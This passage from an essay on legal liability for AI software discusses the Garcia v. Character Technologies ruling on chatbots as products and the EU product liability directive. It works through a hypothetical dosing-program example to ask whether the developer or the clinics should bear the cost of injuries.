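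A federal court reached a compromise in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another teenager's death. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which treats the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction would suit the Raines' argument about design choices, but it may be hard to apply to a language model because the developer's training choices affect nearly everything the chatbot writes. The ruling may not be tested much further in *Garcia*, since Calvert wrote in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* in February 2026 that the defendants were likely to settle.

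### Should the party in control pay?

The main argument for making the party in control pay is that this party can do the most to prevent the next injury. Suppose the dosing program injures ten patients a year across 200 clinics, and each injury costs €20,000. The developer could fix the program for €50,000. If the developer has to pay for the injuries, the fix saves it €150,000 in the first year. If the clinics have to pay, each loses an average of €1,000 a year, and none of them can rewrite the program. They could share the cost of the fix, but somebody would have to organise 200 clinics and persuade the developer to do the work.

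Companies may respond by using contracts to assign control to their customers. A developer could state that customers modify the program at their own risk, while still sending updates and offering retraining tools. Under the European Union's directive, this would give it little protection against a claim by an injured patient, because its control depends on what it does, permits and is able to do, and no contract can limit its liability to the patient. A clause like the one OpenAI cites against the Raines would therefore fail in a claim under the directive.

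The developer could still shift the cost through its contracts with clinics, by making each clinic promise to reimburse any compensation the developer pays. If national law allows this, the patient still gets the money, but the final cost falls on a clinic that can't fix the program, and the developer has less reason to spend €50,000. The directive also allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to waive its right to recover compensation from that firm, so that the manufacturer bears the cost. This protects small suppliers but gives them less reason to be careful.

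A rule based on the ability to send updates could also tempt developers to give up that ability. The law would then treat them as having less control, and their customers could not get dangerous faults fixed. This is a real risk with cheap devices that companies don't support after selling them. It is probably smaller for a medical program, since a court could find that a program nobody can correct was already unsafe when it was sold.

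The more general worry is that liability will keep useful products off the market, as it might with the skin-cancer program if its developer had to pay for every error. The directive requires payment only for defects, so the developer could argue that patients were not entitled to expect a perfect program. But it couldn't be sure of winning, and a small firm might be unable to bear that uncertainty or afford insurance. There is no evidence yet on how many products the new rules will deter. The European Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the rules' costs and benefits and on the availability of insurance.
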